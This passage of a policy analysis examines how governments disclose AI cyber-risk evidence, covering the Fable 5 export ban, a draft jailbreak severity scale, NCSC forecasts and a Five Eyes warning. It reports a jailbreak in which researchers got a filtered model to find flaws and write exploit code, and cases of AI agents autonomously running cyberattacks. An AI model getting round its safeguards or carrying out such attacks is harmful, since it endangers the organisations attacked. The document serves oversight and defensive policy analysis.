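If the government doesn't publish its test results, the public must rely more on testers that the companies choose. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that his organisation had investigated OpenAI's hacking incident at the company's invitation, and that confidentiality agreements prevented its researchers from discussing parts of the work. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories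 to become federal test sites. The senators would also open testing to universities and other independent groups.

### Why Britain is not a clean comparison

OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with AISI even though it has published hacking results on American models since April. AISI has published these results despite its close ties to intelligence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

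Comparing the two countries can't establish whether publishing made anyone safer, because they differ in too many other ways. AISI has far more money than CAISI and, by Transformer's count, more than three times its staff, so it would probably publish more even if both had the same rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately and the companies didn't mention them.

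The political risks of publishing also differ between Britain and the United States. AISI mostly reports on foreign companies' products, while an American agency that exposes a weakness in an American model may harm a leading exporter. When AISI publishes nothing on a subject, the reason is hard to judge, because Britain's most sensitive tests may take place inside GCHQ and never appear on AISI's website.

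The comparison also fails because anyone can read the reports that Britain's AISI publishes, including hospital managers in Ohio and criminals anywhere. If American hospitals turned out to be no worse defended than British ones, Washington's secrecy might have done no harm, or the Americans might have been relying on Britain's results.

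## The Fable 5 export ban and evidence the public could not see

On 12 June 2026, days after news broke that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Officials had learned that researchers could bypass one model's safeguards, but the government published neither its evidence nor any estimate of how dangerous the bypass was. During the 18 days the ban lasted, outsiders had to judge it from official statements, leaks and one expert's account of a report they couldn't read.

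### From a research report to a ban

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block hacking requests. If the filters failed completely, anyone could use Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5.

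Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way to get it to do security work it should have refused. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

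An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Soon after 5 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

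### Four accounts

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had read a report that it believed led to the ban, and said other public models could do everything the report showed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied on social media the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest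 AI models*).

Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who later criticised Gold Eagle, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had tested code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and had needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. She considered this everyday defensive work and called the ban "heavy-handed". She had spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders from export controls, but she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the ban.

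The fourth account, which came from a single unnamed source, was that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Semafor). It was unclear which group this was, how it might have gained access or why the White House suspected it. Anthropic said that officials hadn't mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass and the ban.

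Outsiders could check few of these claims. The government had not released Lutnick's letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review.

| Claim | Who made it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The letter gave no details of the danger | Anthropic | Yes, since 16 June |
| Other models can do the same things | Anthropic | Only with Amazon's test material |
| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass | Sacks | Not without a record of the calls |
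| Amazon's tests showed ordinary defensive work | Moussouris | Only by reading Amazon's report |
| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | Semafor's source | No |

### Was the bypass real?

The secrecy made it easy to confuse four questions: whether the bypass worked, how severe it was, whether anyone was already using it, and whether the ban was a proportionate response.

Nobody seriously disputes that Amazon got Fable 5 to do something its filters should have stopped. Anthropic accepted this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though it called the behaviour a borderline case that the filters blocked only as a precaution. But a bypass alone is weak evidence of danger, because every current model has some. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's launch documents described a bypass that Britain's AISI had developed within hours.

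The government could have announced that its testers had reproduced Amazon's result, and how often the technique worked, without describing the technique itself. OpenAI had disclosed AISI's bypass of GPT-5.5 in much the same way two months earlier.

### Was it severe?

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders made a similar argument. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what Amazon found.

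Administration officials gave Fox Business a far more alarming description, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Moussouris's account of Amazon's report contradicts this, but she did not say she had seen the other companies' findings.

Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could do the tasks in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what the same technique could have got Fable 5 to do on harder code. Testers could have found out by trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA do something similar in future, by reproducing each reported bypass, trying variants and testing it on other companies' models. The government could then publish a severity rating and the comparison between models while keeping the prompts and test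 code secret.

CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old filters, the case for the ban looks weaker. But the public knows of that judgement only from Anthropic, which benefits from it. A short statement from CAISI could have confirmed or corrected Anthropic's account.

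### Was anyone already using it?

The claim about China changed when Nolan (2026) repeated it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* says Semafor reported that the US government suspected, on unclear evidence, that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. Semafor's article instead describes suspected access to Mythos, and someone with that access does not need to get round Fable 5's filters.

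The suspicion may go back to an earlier dispute. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before, when it learned that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan describe a dispute over a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links with China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Korean company named in news reports denies having links with China. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the case Semafor's source had in mind.

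Officials could have stated whether they had evidence that attackers were using the bypass, and how confident they were, without revealing how they knew. They could have shown the intelligence to a congressional committee or a few outside experts with security clearances, and let those reviewers say publicly whether it supported the claim. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, so it could also have searched that data for other uses of the technique and published how many it found.

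### Was the ban proportionate?

A ban on foreign nationals makes more sense as a response to worries about Chinese access than to worries about a bypass, which an American criminal could use just as easily. The ban also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although the bypass concerned Fable 5's filters. CNAS lists milder responses, such as patching the bypass, correcting the safeguards more broadly or checking users' identities.

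Officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to a Politico account summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) faults both sides, arguing that Anthropic should simply have agreed to reassess its safeguards and that formal assessments should replace phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

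In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, and said the letter hadn't needed review by other departments. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the demand to Anthropic, so any evaluation was either very quick or already under way when he called. An earlier start is plausible, because the Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

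Four members of Congress from both parties had written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the basis of the decision. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requested the technical evaluations, the date when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic and the criteria for lifting the ban. It also asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and suggested a classified meeting if necessary. Officials could have released the date and criteria without helping attackers, though the evaluations might have contained secrets.

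### The government's reasons for secrecy

Urgency is a good reason to act before publishing evidence. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release, and officials couldn't rule out within hours that Amazon's technique unlocked them. A government can reverse a temporary ban but not a successful attack on a bank. This argument justifies withholding the evidence for the first days much better than for the next two weeks, when officials had time to prepare a short public summary.

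Protecting sources is also a serious concern. If officials learned about Chinese access from intercepted messages, describing the evidence could have cut off that source. Companies that report problems may want confidentiality too. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and another investor might now hesitate to report a finding that could shut down its partner's product.

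A public description could also have taught others the technique. Attackers couldn't use it on Fable 5 while the model was offline, and Moussouris published the key wording on 15 June anyway, but the technique might still have worked on other models, or on Fable 5 when it returned. Keeping the wording secret would have done ordinary users little harm, since Anthropic could repair the filters for all of them at once.

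None of these reasons explains why officials would withhold the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. Amazon had already told Anthropic about its finding, so the omission may not have delayed the fix much, but Anthropic still had to guess which problem the government wanted it to solve.

### A new filter and its cost

On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote in his letter that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

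Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, rapid warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If one coding request in 10,000 came from an attacker and the filter wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

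In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the burden falls on organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5. A programmer at a small hospital may get help from a weaker model when fixing code, while a large bank in Project Glasswing gets the best model. Anthropic said it would refine the filter to reduce such errors.

### A draft scale for bypasses

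During the dispute, neither side could cite an accepted measure of jailbreak severity. Anthropic has since begun to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company had published a draft by 3 July, but called it an early version for comment rather than an agreed standard.

Anthropic's draft scores a bypass on four points:

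- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers can learn the technique

The total score sets the severity level, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If a bypass gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide, the scoring stops and the bypass gets a 0.

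Under that rule, the public would have seen the main disagreement over Fable 5. If other models can do everything the bypass unlocked, as Anthropic says, the first score is zero and the other three don't matter, but if it unlocked abilities unique to Mythos 5, as officials said, the first score is high. An agency could publish that score and the names of the models it compared without revealing the technique.

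The score depends heavily on who assigns it. A developer that wants to keep selling its model has a reason to find that attackers gain little, while an agency that has just banned the model has a reason to find that they gain a lot. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do the scoring and decide what to disclose. It proposes a similar scale that also takes into account whether a bypass works only in a single exchange or through a long session in which the model acts as an agent.

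Anthropic has also opened a reporting programme for hacking-related bypasses of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* explains that researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may tell other affected developers, and can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic. If Amazon's researchers had reported under those terms, outside experts could eventually have read the evidence.

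## National threat assessments written for the public

In the Fable 5 dispute, officials acted in a hurry and did not publish their evidence. An agency writing a public threat assessment can choose its timing and words, but readers still see its conclusions without most of the evidence. They can later compare its forecasts with what happened. Britain's NCSC has published two assessments of how AI will change hacking, in January 2024 and May 2025, and many of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

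### From secret intelligence to a public sentence

The NCSC doesn't describe how it wrote either assessment, but it follows common standards for British intelligence analysts. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an official, maintains these standards for a profession of more than 1,700 people, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which includes the PHIA's team.

Suppose an analyst has an intercepted message in which a foreign hacker praises an AI model, a security company's records of how soon attacks follow a patch, and an academic test of AI-written exploits. Under the standards in PHIA (2025), she should consider other explanations, such as the hacker boasting, and separate what she knows from what she assumes. She then writes a judgement that events could prove wrong, with a probability and a timeframe. A version with references to the main evidence stays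 on file for auditors, and the public gets the judgement without the references.

The probability comes from a fixed scale. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these approximate ranges.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
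| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgements don't come from numerical data, and a figure such as 62% would look too precise. But readers who don't check the scale that defines these words may misunderstand them. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz about such phrases, and they disagreed most about "realistic possibility" (Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). The median answer for that phrase was 60%, according to figures in *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026), so a typical reader would think the event more likely than not when the analyst meant the opposite. The participants were volunteers who saw the phrases without context, so readers of a full report with the scale printed at the front may understand them better.

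The NCSC's press releases presented some findings with more certainty than the assessments themselves. In 2024 its analysts judged that criminals' use of AI would "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat, but the NCSC's headline described the threat as "expected to rise with AI". The 2025 assessment described "a risk" that developers would put fast releases ahead of security. The NCSC wrote in its press release that they would "almost certainly" do so, which means a probability of at least 95% on the official scale.

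Analysts are also supposed to rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. This rating is separate from the probability, because two judgements can both be "highly likely" when one is based on years of good data and the other on a single informant. Neither NCSC assessment includes these ratings. The 2025 one also doesn't show which judgements have changed since 2024, although analysts are supposed to do this too under the standards. Including the ratings and the changes would have helped readers and revealed very little to a hostile intelligence service.

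### Five forecasts and what happened

The first two judgements below come from the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which was published on 24 January 2024 and covers two years. The other three come from the assessment of 7 May 2025.

| Judgement | Stated probability | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks (2024) | Almost certain | Too vague to score |
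| AI will give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network (2024) | None | Too cautious |
| AI will further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation (2025) | Almost certain | Right |
| In the near term, only highly capable states will harness AI's full potential (2025) | None | Probably too cautious |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will arrive by 2027 (2025) | Unlikely | Undecided, but looks too cautious |

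The NCSC's first forecast, from January 2024, may well have been right. By spring 2026 Britain was suffering a record number of serious incidents, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. But officials attributed most of them to hostile states and didn't say how many involved AI. The NCSC had never said how it would measure AI's contribution. It had written that increases in the volume and impact of attacks would show that attackers had used AI. By that test, any increase confirms the forecast, even one with another cause. Later in 2024, the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* said criminals were already using AI to increase attacks, and referred readers to the January forecast.

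The second forecast is easier to score because the NCSC was more specific. A table in the 2024 assessment rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. The NCSC predicted that AI would give states and organised criminals minimal help in moving from machine to machine inside a network, and would give novices none. In September 2025, four months before the forecast period ended, Anthropic detected the campaign it blamed on a Chinese state group. Claude moved from one part of the victims' networks to another, according to HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The help was more than minimal if Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the work was even roughly right.

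The NCSC's third prediction, that defenders would have less time, has held up well. In August 2026, attackers began a campaign against hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut print servers were disclosed. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to choose targets. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* adds that attackers increasingly use AI to compare old and new versions of software and work out what a patch fixed. However, the NCSC didn't predict how much time defenders would lose, so a reduction of any size would have fit its prediction.

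The fourth depends on what counts as AI's "full potential". Anthropic's first year of misuse data suggests that AI let some low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The law firm notes that Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, which the best attackers may avoid. States could therefore still be far ahead in ways nobody has reported. But the NCSC had expected AI to help novices with opportunistic information gathering and disruption, and several novices went well beyond that.

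### Did fully automated attacks arrive early?

The fifth forecast matters most to defenders because an attack that needs no human operator can hit many victims at once. The NCSC wrote that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". It didn't define "advanced" or say whether "to 2027" meant the start or the end of that year.

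Five cases from 2025 and 2026 came close to what the NCSC thought unlikely. In the Chinese case that Anthropic reported, people still made a few important decisions for each target. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an AI agent that carried out a whole extortion operation, although a human had set it up and the systems it attacked were neglected, according to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026).

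Later that month, Unit 42 described an attacker who sent an AI agent a single instruction over the messaging service Telegram. When the agent's first targets looked unpromising, it compared other products, searched for popular exploit code and chose a new target itself, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. In November, Google reported a system called exploit_agent, which it found on a server the operator had left exposed. The system could read new patches, write exploits for the flaws they fixed and launch them without human help. It also had scripts for exploring a victim's network afterwards. Google said such attack tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed, which is a reason not to call them advanced.

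Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes the most sophisticated attack, in which AI agents used more than 50 known techniques to get through a company's layers of defence. This work would normally take human teams about two weeks. A human attacker still directed the operation and negotiated the ransom.

Each case therefore meets part of the NCSC's description, but none clearly meets all of it. The forecast's score depends heavily on which definition is used. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If "unlikely" means 30%, the NCSC scores 0.3² = 0.09 if no such attack happens within the forecast period and 0.7² = 0.49 if one does. Even a score of 0.49 wouldn't prove that the analysts reasoned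 badly, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten.

The five scores suggest that the NCSC did well when it predicted that AI would make an existing problem worse, and less well when it predicted what AI would not yet do. It had warned readers in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely", but a company planning its defences would probably have paid more attention to the specific limits it had predicted for AI.

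### The patch wave and the shrinking lag

In 2026 the agencies supplemented their long assessments with short notices that they could write in days. On 1 May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers flaws built up over decades. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" across all types of software, including commercial and open-source. He advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems, automate updates where they could, and accept that they might have to replace some old technology.

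Whitehouse gave no date or probability, but the evidence soon supported him. Microsoft's June release contained 206 patches, its largest ever, and the PHP emergency followed in October. The wave had arguably begun before he wrote, since Mozilla had already reported fixing 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single version of Firefox. The warning was still useful to organisations that hadn't noticed, and other agencies repeated it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's response team, passed it on five days later in *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026). By 18 May Whitehouse was arguing on a podcast, Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (2026), that patching faster would not be enough and that organisations also needed to expose fewer systems to the internet.

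The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) changed its message even faster. It published its first notice, ASD (2026), on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and relied on Anthropic's account of what the model could do. For its second notice, three weeks later, ASD had AISI's test results and Mozilla's figures. It also reported that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws, and concluded that defenders could no longer safely assume that attackers would lag the best models "by many months".

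That statement is hard to check, because "many" could mean four months or twelve. AISI later estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking, which some readers would still call many. Finding flaws is also only part of an attack. But attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models. Some steal access to commercial ones, and TechRadar describes underground shops that resell that access for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens.

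In a later notice, ASD gave another reason to expect a short lag. It explained that a good harness, the software that plans a model's tasks, checks its results and coordinates several models, can make mid-tier models perform about as well as the best ones. A criminal might therefore catch up by improving the harness without changing the model. ASD named the five companies it had consulted, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so readers could take their commercial interests into account. The NCSC's assessments mention "industry knowledge" but don't name any companies.

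### Ireland's survey and America's single phrase

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) was more open about its method than the NCSC. NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers attacks on the AI systems that Irish public bodies use, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. The centre reviewed existing research, designed the study with a group of public-sector representatives, surveyed them and interviewed some public bodies. It lists its sources and publishes the survey results.

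Those results are weak, which readers know only because the centre published the details. It sent the survey to 77 people and received 12 replies (16%). Nine of the 12, or three quarters, had AI policies and some basic security controls. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share among all 77 could be anywhere from under half to over nine tenths. People who already take AI security seriously may also have been more likely to reply.

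The list of sources also lets readers find mistakes. For example, the assessment dates an incident involving the AI software Langflow to January 2025 but cites a flaw with a 2026 reference number, so either the date or the reference is probably wrong. The assessment uses invented scenarios and past cases rather than probabilities or forecasts, so readers cannot score it as they can the NCSC's.

Congress requires American intelligence agencies to publish an Annual Threat Assessment. The 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) covers subjects as varied as fentanyl and Arctic icebreakers. Its section on AI mentions hacking only in a phrase about AI's potential to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations". The section on cyberattacks doesn't mention AI, although Anthropic had published its report on the Chinese campaign four months earlier.

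The director of national intelligence said more when she presented the assessment to senators on 18 March. She told them that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats and cited an August 2025 case in which attackers used an AI tool to extort health services, governments and religious institutions (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). The agencies had evidently cleared that case for public release, so secrecy doesn't explain its absence from the assessment's section on cyberattacks.

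*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) praised the treatment of AI but complained that the agencies hedged about specific ongoing hacking operations. OODA Loop's *Why restraint defines the 2026 threat assessment* replied that an unclassified report for a wide readership is meant to raise awareness rather than persuade. That is a fair defence of leaving out intelligence on particular hackers but a poor one of the AI section, because one phrase doesn't make readers aware of much, and a water company, unlike Congress, can't ask for a classified briefing.

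### Familiar advice and missing evidence

Critics often say that public assessments repeat known advice and give no evidence. The NCSC's two reports largely lack evidence, citing no named incidents, data or studies to support their judgements. ASD's second notice and the Irish assessment both include evidence, and neither had to expose a secret source to do so.

The advice is familiar. In May 2026, Australia's Home Affairs department told government agencies that they could stay protected without the most advanced AI models and pointed them to existing security rules, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Repeating old advice makes sense if attackers are using old methods faster. The NCSC predicted in 2025 that AI would mostly improve existing techniques, and ASD reached the same view after seeing the tests of Mythos Preview. Public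 bodies in the Irish survey also wanted the basics, asking for a checklist of "must have" security controls.

Some of the advice was new, and agencies didn't always agree on it. ASD's first notice suggested patching every day and considering every patch, whatever its severity rating, because an attacker can combine several minor flaws. *Are you ready for the patch wave*, from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, said that not every flaw needs immediate action. A large bank may be able to follow ASD's advice, but a small firm that tries to install every patch at once could take longer to fix the flaw that attackers are using. If an agency published its evidence on how often attackers combine minor flaws, it would help both decide which advice to follow.

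### Who acts on the assessments

Many of the people who read these warnings pass them on. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) briefed clients on advisories from ASD and two Australian financial regulators, and told them to re-evaluate their preparedness and governance. AICD, the institute for company directors, published guidance with ASD and told its members about the regulators' warnings. In August ASD published its own advice for boards, asking directors to review how frontier AI could affect their company.

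This shows that the warnings reach people who control budgets, but not that they lead anyone to spend more or patch faster. No published study seems to have measured that effect for any of these assessments. A regulator could test it by sending a warning to half the firms it supervises a month before the rest, then comparing how quickly the two groups update their internet-facing systems. The delay would put the second group at some risk, so the test would suit general advice better than an urgent alert.

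Even without such a study, there is a good argument that official judgements can convince company directors of a risk when technical reports can't. Suppose the security manager of a bus company wants money to replace old servers. Her directors can't tell whether a model's score on a hacking test should worry them, but they understand a warning from a national agency. They also know that if they ignore the warning and criminals then shut down the ticketing system, customers and regulators will ask about it. Lawyers and directors' institutes keep summarising these documents, which suggests that boards are interested in them, although law firms also gain business from worried clients.

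But boards that act on an agency's authority rather than its evidence will also act on its mistakes. A board that read in 2025 that advanced attacks would still need skilled people might have postponed buying faster detection tools until 2027. The NCSC could reduce this risk by publishing its expired forecasts, with what happened and what its analysts would now change. It could rely only on public events to avoid revealing intelligence, and boards could better judge how far to trust the next assessment.

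## Joint warnings and guidance from allied agencies

On 22 June 2026 the leaders of six cyber security agencies signed a joint public warning about AI, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CISA and the NSA both signed for the United States. The three-page warning is addressed to company boards and executives.

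### A forecast and five actions

The agencies expect frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both attack and defence. They add, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also list five things to do.

1. Cut unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that don't need to be exposed.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
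4. Limit who can reach critical systems, and check identities properly.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies admit that these actions are not new. They also urge organisations to use AI to defend themselves, because attackers already use it.

The statement gives no evidence for the forecast, such as test results or incidents, and no probability. It doesn't name any model, company or hostile state, or list any indicators of compromise. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called it "light on details".

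Nobody will be able to score the forecast the way they can score some of the NCSC's, because "months" could mean eighteen months, and the agencies didn't explain what would count as a transformation or whose expectations the models would exceed. In June 2026, Anthropic presumably expected very different things of the models than a regional software company did.

### What reporters added

Several journalists misreported the statement by adding details. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the alliance expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak to reach the general public within the year. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* correctly noted that the agencies had named no models, but also said harmful ones were "months away" from public availability. The statement does not use that phrase or make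 any forecast about public release.

Other reports made the danger sound worse. Regan's CNN story, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, described models that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, a Decoder article that relied on the Guardian, went further and described the models as "capable of taking down governments". NDTV attributed the statement to the alliance's intelligence oversight council, which is a different body.

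The misreadings lead to different decisions. A hospital board that thinks dangerous models will become public next spring may put off spending until then, even though GPT-5.5 was already on sale and criminals were using AI. The statement doesn't mention China, but Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, told CyberScoop that it underscored how close China was to matching American AI. He argued for giving federal agencies and infrastructure companies access to advanced American models.

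Garbarino may have been close to what some officials were thinking. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials privately said that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. The Japanese company Sakana AI had just launched a system that switches between publicly available models and, the company claimed, performs as well as Mythos. The official text did not give the rise of foreign models as a reason. That reason would have been useful to banks, because it suggests that American limits on American models won't protect them for long.

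### Why the text is so general

The agencies haven't described how they drafted the statement, but joint authorship encourages vagueness. If six agencies each have an 80% chance of accepting a specific claim and decide independently, the chance that all six accept it is only about 26% (0.8^6). Close allies tend to agree with each other, so the real figure would be higher, but a sentence that no agency can object to is still the most likely to survive. The joint statement only recommends faster patching, for example, even though CISA cut the deadline for fixing serious flaws in federal systems to three days that same month.

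Each partner can also block the release of its own intelligence through originator control. If the best evidence for a claim came from a Canadian intercept, the other four countries would need Canada's consent to publish that evidence.

Hostile intelligence services also read these statements, so naming the model that most worried the agencies would have shown spies which company to steal from. Some of the agencies' knowledge probably came from private access to models. The Decoder reports that American intelligence agencies had seen Fable 5 and Mythos 5 early. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also disclosed that it was working with frontier models, and told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in flaws and incidents. New Zealand could add this detail because its own press release didn't need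 anyone else's agreement.

Politics may have been one reason the statement named neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5. The American ban on foreigners using the two models had been in force for ten days, and it applied to citizens of the other four countries. Naming either model would have raised the question of whether those governments supported the ban. Most news reports connected the statement to the ban anyway.

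None of these reasons explains why the agencies left out evidence that was already public. Britain's AISI had published its test results on models' hacking ability and its estimate of how fast that ability was growing. Two sentences on those results would have given journalists accurate information to print without exposing a source.

Joint texts can be much more specific when they describe attacks that have already happened. The 2025 advisory on Chinese hackers in telephone networks gave addresses and company names, although it had even more signatories. A government can also publish alone if its partners have less at stake. In September 2026, the NSA announced an advisory with the FBI and CISA that accused China-based AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by collecting the models' answers (NSA, 2026). No other Five Eyes country joined the announcement, perhaps because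 the victims were American.

### What six signatures add

A joint warning saves readers from reconciling five national ones. A software maker with customers in Toronto, Leeds and Auckland hears the same demand from every government, to build security into its products from the start, so its executives can't dismiss the advice as one country's preference. But a joint statement of general principles can hide disagreement about details. This one doesn't settle whether a firm should consider every patch, as Australia's ASD had suggested in April, or concentrate on the most urgent ones.

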